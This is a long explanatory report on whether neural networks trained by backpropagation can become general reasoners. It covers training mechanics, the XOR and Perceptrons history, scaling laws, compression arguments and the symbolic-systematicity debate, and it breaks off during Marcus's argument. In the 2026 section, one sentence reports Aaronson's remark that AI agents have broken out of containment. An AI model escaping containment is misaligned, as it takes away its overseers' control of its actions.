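# Can neural networks trained by backpropagation become general reasoners?

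## How backpropagation trains a network, and what is being asked

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine its behaviour. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and engineers set their weights in the same basic way. They measure how wrong the network's output is, use a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over trillions of words of text has produced systems that write software and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about whether it can produce a system that reasons well about almost any kind of problem. Some expect that it will. Others think networks need built-in symbols and rules, and a third group thinks the main obstacle is what we train networks on and how, rather than backpropagation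 itself.

### One step of training

Hinton (1989) described neural networks as simple, neuron-like units that interact through weighted connections. Each unit computes a number, called its activity level. It multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that simply replaces negative totals with zero. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are called "hidden".

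The simplest example has one weight, w, and computes output = w × x. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the target output is 6. The weight should be 3, but training starts from w = 1, so the output is 2. The loss measures how wrong the output is and can be the squared difference between output and target, here (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. By calculus it is 2 × (output − target) × x, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. One more step takes w to 2.92 and the loss below 0.03. A step size of 0.3 would have moved w past 3 to 5.8 and roughly doubled the loss, so engineers have to choose the step size carefully.

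Backpropagation becomes useful when a network has layers. In a network with two weights in a row, a hidden unit computes h = w1 × x and the output is w2 × h. If w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, and the input and target are still 2 and 6, the output is again 2 and the loss 16. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (2 − 6) = −8 per unit of output. Multiplying this by h, which is 1, gives a gradient of −8 for w2. Multiplying −8 by w2 instead gives the rate for the hidden unit, −16, and multiplying that by x gives a gradient of −32 for w1. A small increase in w1 therefore reduces the loss about four times as much as the same increase in w2. In a larger network, the procedure adds up the error signals from all the units that a hidden unit feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and repeats this layer by layer back to the input.

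Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), though others had developed versions of it earlier. Its great advantage is that it takes little computation. The same three wrote in a longer report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), that the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to measure the effect would require a separate run for every weight, and current models have hundreds of billions of weights.

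### What a single layer cannot do

Exclusive-or, or XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network without hidden units cannot compute it, and the proof takes four lines. Such a network switches its output on when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is greater than zero, where b is a constant. XOR then demands all of the following:

- for inputs 0 and 0 (off): b ≤ 0
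- for inputs 1 and 0 (on): w1 + b > 0
- for inputs 0 and 1 (on): w2 + b > 0
- for inputs 1 and 1 (off): w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the two "on" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b > −b. Since b is at most zero, −b is at least zero, and w1 + w2 + b must be positive, which contradicts the last condition. No weights can satisfy all the conditions, so longer training or more data would not help.

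One hidden unit removes the problem. Let h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and let the output be x1 + x2 − 2h.

| x1 | x2 | h | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden unit responds only when both inputs are on, and its signal cancels the sum at the output unit. The bend in max(0, …) matters as much as the extra unit, because layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer, just as doubling and then tripling a number multiplies it by six.

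This simple function played a large part in the history of neural networks. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, learned a single layer of weights, and its learning rule was guaranteed to find weights that solve the task if any exist. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that no such weights exist for many interesting tasks. They knew that a hidden layer could compute the missing functions, but nobody had an equally powerful rule for training one. They recorded their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and in the same sentence called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement.

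Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Funding and researchers moved to programs that manipulate symbols, though how much the book caused this remains controversial. Papert later retold the story in *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert, as an ironic fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, who compete for the research funds of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency. He casts himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

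The 1985 report was a direct reply to Minsky and Papert. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained small networks on XOR hundreds of times, and all but two runs succeeded. The solution they printed took 558 sweeps through the four cases. They went on to parity, the problem of telling whether a string has an odd number of ones, for strings of up to eight bits. When the work appeared as a book chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, they called Minsky and Papert's pessimism "misplaced" but conceded that their results did not guarantee a solution to every solvable problem.

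The theorem was about one kind of machine and the practical success came from another, so neither refuted the other. Much of the later debate has followed the same pattern. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert replied that little of importance had changed and predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up. The 1969 theorems remain true, but that prediction has held up poorly.

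### How developers make a current language model

The leading companies publish little about how they train their models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full public account of training six openly released models. The largest has about 379 billion weights. It is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and processes all the words of its input in parallel through a stack of layers.

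Training starts with predicting the next piece of text. The developers cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to each of about 250,000 possible next tokens. A standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Backpropagation then computes the gradient exactly as in the toy example. The K2 team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The team's pre-training data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which were generated rather than written by people. The team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including longer documents, worked reasoning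 and records of software agents carrying out tasks.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checking procedure (a "verifier") scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 team trained five specialised copies of the model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including abstaining when appropriate). It then merged their weights into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. A verifier can reward a right answer that no human has written out, which matters a good deal for whether training can take a model beyond its data.

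Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason in writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and that learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A network produces each token in one pass through a limited stack of layers, 61 in the largest K2 model, but a chain of thought lets it write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there.

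The phrase "fixed number of layers" now needs qualifying. According to Fortune (2026), Astra reportedly reuses some of its layers, a technique called recurrent depth, although OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had limited its use. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains the idea with a smaller model that sends its data through the same 22 transformer blocks twice. During training, gradients flow back through both passes, so the learning rule is still backpropagation.

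The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In Raschka's account of a model operating a computer, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model predicts a click or keystroke, and the harness carries it out and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails. In training, that outcome becomes feedback. In ordinary use, the weights usually stay the same, and whatever the model picks up is stored in its text and notes.

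"A network trained by backpropagation" is an accurate but slightly misleading label for these systems. The label describes how the weights were set, but what a system can do also depends on the examples, the verifier, how long it can compute before answering, and its tools.

### Can it, could it, did it

Arguments about the limits of neural networks often fail to separate three questions, which can have different answers. Would some setting of the network's weights solve the problem? Can gradient descent find such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computing? Did it find one when this particular network was trained?

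XOR shows how the three questions differ. A single layer cannot express it, so the other two questions do not arise. A network with two hidden units can express it, and gradient descent nearly always finds a solution. But Rumelhart and colleagues reported two runs in which such a network got stuck. It got two of the four cases right and output 0.5 for the others, and more training only made its weights larger. A larger step size was enough to get it unstuck, though someone who had seen only the failed runs might have concluded that such networks cannot compute XOR.

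A network can also fit its training examples without finding the rule behind them. In one experiment in the chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues, two letters determined the four digits that followed. The network was trained on 20 of the 25 possible sequences and then tested on the remaining five, of which it completed four correctly. A second run, identical except for its random starting weights, completed all five. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that on small problems their networks sometimes reached solutions that did not generalise properly. Such solutions can be detected only by testing on new cases, because the network can still score perfectly on its training examples.

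The questions also call for different evidence. Expressivity, meaning what a network could compute with ideal weights, calls for proof, and there are theorems about what a transformer cannot compute when it has to answer at once. Learnability calls for both proof and experiment. The standard example of a function that is easy to express but hard for gradient descent to find is parity over an unknown subset of bits. Determining what a particular network has learned requires testing that network. A failure in a 2023 model is weak evidence about a 2026 model, and weaker still about every network anyone could train.

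### What would count as a general reasoner, and as a wall

In this report, a general reasoner is a system that works out answers to kinds of problems absent from its training, in most subjects, at least as well as capable people do. A system still counts if it makes mistakes or uses chains of thought and tools, since capable people also make mistakes and use paper and calculators.

This differs from the usual industry definition. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its economic use, as systems that work largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's release, as reported in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. A company could in principle meet OpenAI's definition by training a system on each valuable job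 in turn, even if the system never coped with a kind of problem it had not practised. The words "in most subjects" also matter, because excelling at mathematics is not enough by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists scores of about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 57% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level questions, though the two tests are not on a common scale.

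A wall is a limit that more data, more computing and ordinary engineering would not remove. Being slow, expensive or unreliable this year does not qualify. A task for which the necessary data grows so fast that no feasible amount would ever suffice does, because "more" never arrives. If there is a wall, it could lie in any of four places:

- The learning rule. Good weights exist, but gradient descent cannot reach them. Some other way of setting the weights of the same network might.
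- The architecture. The network has no good weights to find, as with a single layer and XOR. A different design could escape, and backpropagation could still train it.
- The data and feedback. The examples lack the necessary information, or the reward favours the wrong thing. Richer experience would help, with the same network and the same rule.
- Computation itself. No computer program of any kind can solve the problem, or none can in a reasonable time. Replacing neural networks would gain nothing, and people would escape the limit only if human thinking does something that no computer can.

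People often locate a limit in one of these places using evidence that bears on another. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) raised the possibility that researchers had got nearly all they could out of backpropagation, which might mean a plateau for AI. Among its reasons were that an image system might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs where a two-year-old needs to see only one, and that a program had described a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. These were fair observations about the systems of the day, but the need for so many examples could come from the learning rule, from a design with too little useful structure, or from learning about the world only through labelled photographs. Progress since then has come with transformers, far more data, and reinforcement learning, while backpropagation has continued to compute the gradients.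 Most of what held back the image systems of 2017 therefore seems to have been something other than backpropagation.

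## The view that gradient training can learn almost any task

If something other than backpropagation held back the image systems of 2017, backpropagation may not hold back their successors either. Proponents of this view expect gradient training to reach almost any skill, provided the network is big enough, the training data is broad enough, and the objective leaves room for improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the view in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that he still believes it. He lists about seven things that matter, none of them a clever new technique: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of items about keeping the arithmetic stable.

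### The brain as a precedent

The human brain is the only general reasoner that everyone agrees exists, and people must learn much of what they do with it, since evolution cannot have prepared anyone for algebra or chess. Defenders of the universal learning hypothesis make the stronger claim that evolution supplied a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough layout and a small stock of simple circuits, and that experience fills in nearly everything else. If they are right, vision, language and planning do not each need their own machinery, and an engineer trying to build a general reasoner could concentrate on the learning procedure.

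Part of the case for this view is that genes hold too little information to specify every connection in the brain. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen notes that human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs. At two bits each, that makes 250 million bits, and he guesses that half of them, equivalent to about 25 million words of English, concern the brain. Describing the brain's 100 trillion connections, at ten numbers per connection, would take about 70 quadrillion bits. Even the whole genome's three billion base pairs hold only six billion bits, some ten million times too few. Genes can lay down the brain's general architecture, but something else has to settle the details. That could be learning, growth by simple repeated rules, or both.

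The best-known experiment suggests that learning plays a large part in shaping what a brain region does. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's team reported rerouting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, the region that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex then developed columns of cells tuned to particular orientations, similar to those in the visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. As Nielsen says, these tests measured only the crudest aspects of sight.

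Believers in evolved modules reply that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one region can remove a single ability such as recognising faces, and that many mammals behave in complex ways straight after birth. For similar reasons, Marvin Minsky thought that intelligence comes from a large "society" of different mechanisms with no single principle behind them.

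Proponents of universal learning answer that a brain region may specialise because of what it is connected to. On this view, the visual cortex processes vision because it receives signals from the eyes. Damage destroys whatever a region has learned, and patients often regain lost skills as other regions take over. But recovery is often incomplete, and rewired cortex works less well than the original. The proponents seem to have a stronger case than their opponents about the cortex but a weaker one about the whole brain, since a newborn foal plainly starts with more than a learning rule.

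The brain shows that a physical learning system can become a general reasoner. Unless brains do something that no computer can, this suggests that computation itself is not the barrier, but it does not show that gradient descent can produce a general reasoner. Neuroscientists have not settled which learning rule the brain uses, and a child learns from vastly less text than a language model. Amodei calls this gap "a genuine puzzle", but guesses that it doesn't matter. He says language models start from random weights, whereas "our brain isn't just a blank slate", so he places their training somewhere between human learning and human evolution. That comparison makes the amount of data they need less worrying, but it also gives up part of the argument from the brain, because it attributes some of human generality to evolution.

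### One recipe for many kinds of data

Engineers have seldom needed a new learning rule to train networks on a new subject. Transformers recognise images once engineers cut the pictures into patches and feed them in like words. Networks that practised against copies of themselves reached professional standard at Go, Dota and StarCraft. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned by gradient descent from known structures, and robotics researchers train transformers to output movements instead of words. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) describes a transformer that generates data about individual biological cells. The paper reuses the formula that relates a language model's loss to its size and amount of training data, but measures the data in cells instead of tokens.

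The method is not quite as uniform as the list suggests. AlphaFold's designers built in features suited to proteins, including ways of comparing related sequences and handling three-dimensional geometry. The list also mostly shows one method producing many specialized networks. A network trained only on cells cannot play Go, whereas a general reasoner has to handle problems outside its training.

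Amodei's evidence on that point is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. He recalls that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction, and that getting better at fiction did little to improve its performance on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model would continue the pattern by performing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. He thinks reinforcement learning is now following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says Anthropic builds such training tasks to make the model generalise, as broad text did, rather than to cover every skill one by one. This is one insider's recollection, not a controlled experiment, but it does identify breadth of training as a possible source of the generality.

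### What the scaling laws predict

The most quantitative support for the view comes from scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers and fitted their final loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor on the loss, which researchers usually interpret as the unpredictability of text itself. The other two terms are the extra loss from a limited network, which shrinks as a power of N, and from limited data, which shrinks as a power of D.

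The original coefficients fitted the data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure and traced the problem to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies them to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built using its results, and to a hypothetical successor with ten times the weights and ten times the text.

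| Weights | Tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

The successor needs about a hundred times as much computing to raise the geometric mean of the probability it gives to the correct next token from about 13.9% to 15.2%. At the loss floor, that mean would be 16.2%. Halving the data penalty alone takes nearly seven times as much text.

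Believers in scaling care more about the regularity of these gains than their size. Developers can train small models, fit a curve, and predict roughly what a much larger one will achieve. However, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the reconstructed data stop at about 16 billion weights and 318 billion tokens, so both rows of the table are extrapolations. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports experiments in which models trained on far more text than usual for their size kept improving, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

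A network's loss can also fall without its reasoning improving, because the loss is an average over every token. In a written proof, grammar and routine algebra determine most of the tokens, and the few that express the decisive step hardly affect the average. A network could therefore lower its loss for a long time by learning more names and idioms.

The evidence on whether loss predicts ability is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. In the rest, skills appeared suddenly or got worse as models grew. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss tracks capability as long as the training data stay the same, even across different architectures. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining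 to Post-Training* (2026) reports something similar for models that learned a game from records of human play. For a fixed amount of computing, the balance of model size and data that best predicted human moves was also close to the best one for solving puzzles. Loss therefore seems to be a decent guide to ability only when the models being compared learned from the same body of data. We also can't tell from the scaling formula which abilities depend on the last few hundredths of loss above the floor.

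Patel pointed out to Amodei that reinforcement learning has no comparable publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. With this pattern, each equal gain in score requires multiplying the total training time by the same factor.

### The Bitter Lesson

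In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing have beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". His claim is about the history of the whole field, whereas scaling laws describe how more computing affects a given network.

In Sutton's examples, built-in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, then progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. Chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later beat those models with even less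 human knowledge. Vision researchers designed detectors for edges and other features, then replaced them with networks that learn their own. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computing, because a researcher who treats computing power as fixed will rely on human knowledge, which helps for about the length of a project.

Computer vision has continued in the same direction since he wrote. The networks he praised still had some structure built in, notably convolution, which applies one small filter across the whole image. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that designs with even weaker built-in structure have largely replaced them.

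However, the essay is weaker support for gradient training in particular than people often assume. Sutton names two methods that scale, search and learning, and the 1997 chess program relied on search with little learning. His lesson would apply equally to a future learning rule that made better use of computing. Sutton himself does not regard today's language models as the fulfilment of his argument. But the history does undermine the expectation that a stalled system needs its designers to add their theory of thinking by hand.

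### Prediction as compression

The usual explanation of why predicting text should produce reasoning starts from the fact that prediction and compression are the same task. An ideal code uses −log₂(p) bits for a token to which the predictor gave probability p, which is the training loss measured in bits instead of nats. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats per token is about 2.84 bits. A lower loss means a smaller file, and the smallest file exploits whatever process made the data. Counting how often each digit occurs reveals no pattern in a million digits of pi, but a short program that calculates pi reproduces them all. Similarly, the most compact way to predict the answers to millions of different sums is to do arithmetic.

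Any set of data fits more than one process, however. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that an unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to guess what it does to 0. Most people would say 0. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. One of them is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and it gives 9. This is a case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learner with no prior preference among functions can't do better than chance on new cases. The learner can't get its first preference from past experience either, because learning from that experience would also require a preference.

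Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that the preference should be for short programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out the definition. Feed a universal computer every possible program p, and give each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length ℓ(p) in bits. The prior probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

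M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The probability of a given next bit is the weight of the programs that fit the data so far and continue with that bit, divided by the weight of all the programs that fit so far. If only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 20, and they give different next bits, the shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of about 99.9%.

Solomonoff's method is guaranteed never to do worse than a rival predictor with a k-bit program by more than about k bits in total, however long the sequence. A system that came close to this on real-world data could learn almost anything learnable.

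There are reasons to think that neural networks favor simple functions. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between three researchers, Lucius suggests that many more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one, so a search starting from random weights is more likely to land on a simple one. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping weights small amounts to a strong preference for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues also mention that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the outputs of random programs until it approximated Solomonoff's predictions.

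But the comparison is loose in several places. Solomonoff's method is not computable, and no computable method can match it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. The proof also applies to brains, if brains are computable. Sterkenburg adds that which programs count as short depends on the choice of universal computer, and that two choices can assign very different probabilities to the same finite sequence. He also doubts that simplicity explains the guarantee, which follows from giving every program some weight, whether or not short ones get more.

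The most important difference here is that Solomonoff's method considers every program at once, while gradient descent can reach only what a series of small improvements leads to. Lucius's colleague Dmitry objects that training often can't find the simplest solution, and gives parity as his example. Ebtekar and colleagues, who favour the comparison, acknowledge that nobody has shown whether the preference extends to all short programs or what it means for practical training. The compression argument gives good reason to think that a successful predictor would have to reason, but much less reason to think that backpropagation will find that predictor.

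### Limits that fell, and forecasts that failed

Many people hold this view because of neural networks' track record more than any theory. Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, list the supposed walls that critics have pointed to since the 1960s. Critics first said that neural networks could not compute functions like XOR. After backpropagation solved that problem, they said that the networks were too hard to train, then that they lacked data and computing power, and after 2012 that they needed too many hand-labelled examples. When GPT-3 was a leading model, Browning and LeCun named symbolic reasoning as the latest supposed wall and advised readers "not to mistake hurdles for walls".

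*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), showed that AI took until 2015 to match people on benchmarks from 1998, and has matched them on newer benchmarks faster and faster. In mathematics, models went from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

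This is real evidence, but it needs some discounting because a list of limits that have been overcome leaves out those that remain, and benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that are just out of reach. Overcoming these limits also took new architectures, new kinds of data and new stages of training, as well as larger networks. The record therefore supports backpropagation, which was kept through all these changes, more than the idea that the current design only has to grow. Browning and LeCun themselves deny that scaling up is enough. The limits that were overcome were mostly observed failures that people had projected forward. The theorem about single-layer networks still holds, but engineers found ways around it.

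Optimists have also made mistakes, about how quickly a learned skill would replace a worker. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals were still training and hiring them. Networks had become good at reading some kinds of scan, but a radiologist's job involves more than that, and hospitals change slowly. Amodei forecast in 2025 that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but calls it "a very weak criterion", because writing the lines is only part of a software engineer's work. The pessimists' mistake in these cases was about what networks could learn, so only theirs bears directly on whether there is a limit to what networks can learn.

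### Who moved in 2026

Several prominent observers changed their minds during 2026, largely because of mathematics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his sceptical colleagues would have named AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium Prize problems among the signs that it was time to panic. Both have now happened. He declines to set a harder test, and writes that "the wild prophecies have come true". In his December introduction to *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post by Braverman (2026), he referred in passing to a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world".

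Aaronson's argument is about treating evidence honestly. He offers no theory of why training works, but his argument is a challenge to anyone who once said that networks would never do such things and now says that those things don't count.

Patel's view changed more, and in less time. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much never made discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Models were now doing that in mathematics. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's caution that there is very little evidence yet of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem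 without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, since laboratories mainly want changes that measurably improve a model.

Patel's forecast for 2030 could still be right if gradient training is not enough, because automated researchers might find a method to replace it. Amodei's forecast depends more directly on gradient training. He gives a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Apart from wars and other accidents, the doubt he admits to is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

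## The view that networks need built-in symbols and rules

An old objection to neural networks is that reasoning means applying rules to symbols, as in algebra, and that a network that only adjusts the strengths of its connections will not acquire such rules however much data it gets. On this view, designers have to build the rules in.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), gave the objection its best-known form. Jerry Fodor was a philosopher and Zenon Pylyshyn a psychologist, and they were responding to the wave of network research that followed the revival of backpropagation. Their subject was the human mind, not machines. The argument goes roughly like this:

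1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only good explanation is that thoughts consist of reusable parts, which rules combine as grammar combines words, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
3. A network either lacks such structured representations or has them because it implements a symbol system.
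4. So the mind is not a network at the level of thought. At most, a network is the hardware that a symbol system runs on.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. They bet that animals don't either. If we can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they expect we can also teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Their opponents denied that human abilities are unlimited in any useful sense, so Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on systematicity, which is harder to deny, instead of the more familiar claim that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences.

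The case against networks rests on an example in which each complete thought has its own unit. The units for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have similar labels, but nothing inside the network connects them, so it could easily have one without the other. Such a network could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or draw the inference only from premises it acquired on a particular day of the week. An engineer could decide to include both units every time, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that someone then has to explain why the same thing happens in nature, and that the only known mechanism is a symbol system.

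This argument is about how a network represents thoughts, not about backpropagation itself. It depends on systematicity having no other explanation.

### Structured vectors and learned systematicity

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that the argument against networks would rule out even those that implement an ordinary computer. Everyone agrees that a network can do this and that a computer can handle structured sentences, so a step in the argument must be wrong. Chalmers thinks the mistake is the claim that it makes no difference whether a pattern across many units or a single unit represents each idea. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that network researchers had made numerous attempts to represent structure.

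One of these came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whose *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* represents each item and each role in a sentence as a list of numbers (a vector). To attach an item to a role, the network multiplies every number in the item's list by every number in the role's list. It then adds together the results for all the roles.

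In a small example, the vector (1, 0) represents Ann and (0, 1) represents Bob, while (1, 1) represents the role of lover and (1, −1) the role of loved.

| Sentence | Who loves | Who is loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann loves Bob | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Bob loves Ann | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 1 |

The two sentences have the same parts but different sums. The lover in the first sentence can be found by multiplying each half of its sum by the lover vector, adding the products within each half, and dividing by two. The first half gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the second gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and the resulting vector, (1, 0), represents Ann. The structure can be recovered even though the two roles share the same units. The two people would also share units if their vectors had fewer zeros. If a sentence has too many roles for the number of units, the bindings gradually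 become less distinct.

Smolensky's scheme answers the claim that networks cannot represent structure, but he designed it by hand. Chalmers tested whether a network can learn to use structure. He had one network compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. A second network, trained by backpropagation, learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive, whereas a conventional program would first unpack the sentence into its words. The network trained on 75 of the 125 possible pairs and then converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly.

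The result is real but small, because the compressing network had already trained on all 250 sentences and the test sentences only rearranged familiar words. Chalmers also concedes that people can learn a transformation like this without seeing more than half of all possible sentences.

Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin had already objected to this kind of answer. They wanted an explanation of why minds must be systematic, and said that showing a network can be systematic doesn't provide one. Chalmers replies that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that what matters is whether normal development reliably produces a systematic mind. Anyone who wants to build a general reasoner can settle for less than Fodor and McLaughlin demand, because it doesn't matter if other weights would make the network unsystematic, as long as training reliably avoids them.

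### A network that copies only even numbers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that training does not reliably give networks general rules. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) accepts that networks can represent such rules but denies that they learn them from examples. His argument therefore differs from Minsky and Papert's proof about XOR, which showed that no suitable weights existed.

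Marcus is interested in operations over variables. In the rule f(x) = x, the variable x is a placeholder for any value at all, and a system that has the rule can apply it to values it has never met. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, illustrates this with a puzzle:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Nearly everyone answers 1111. But the training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so they fit the rule "copy the first three digits and then write 0" just as well. When Marcus trained a small network on only even numbers, it generally answered 1110.

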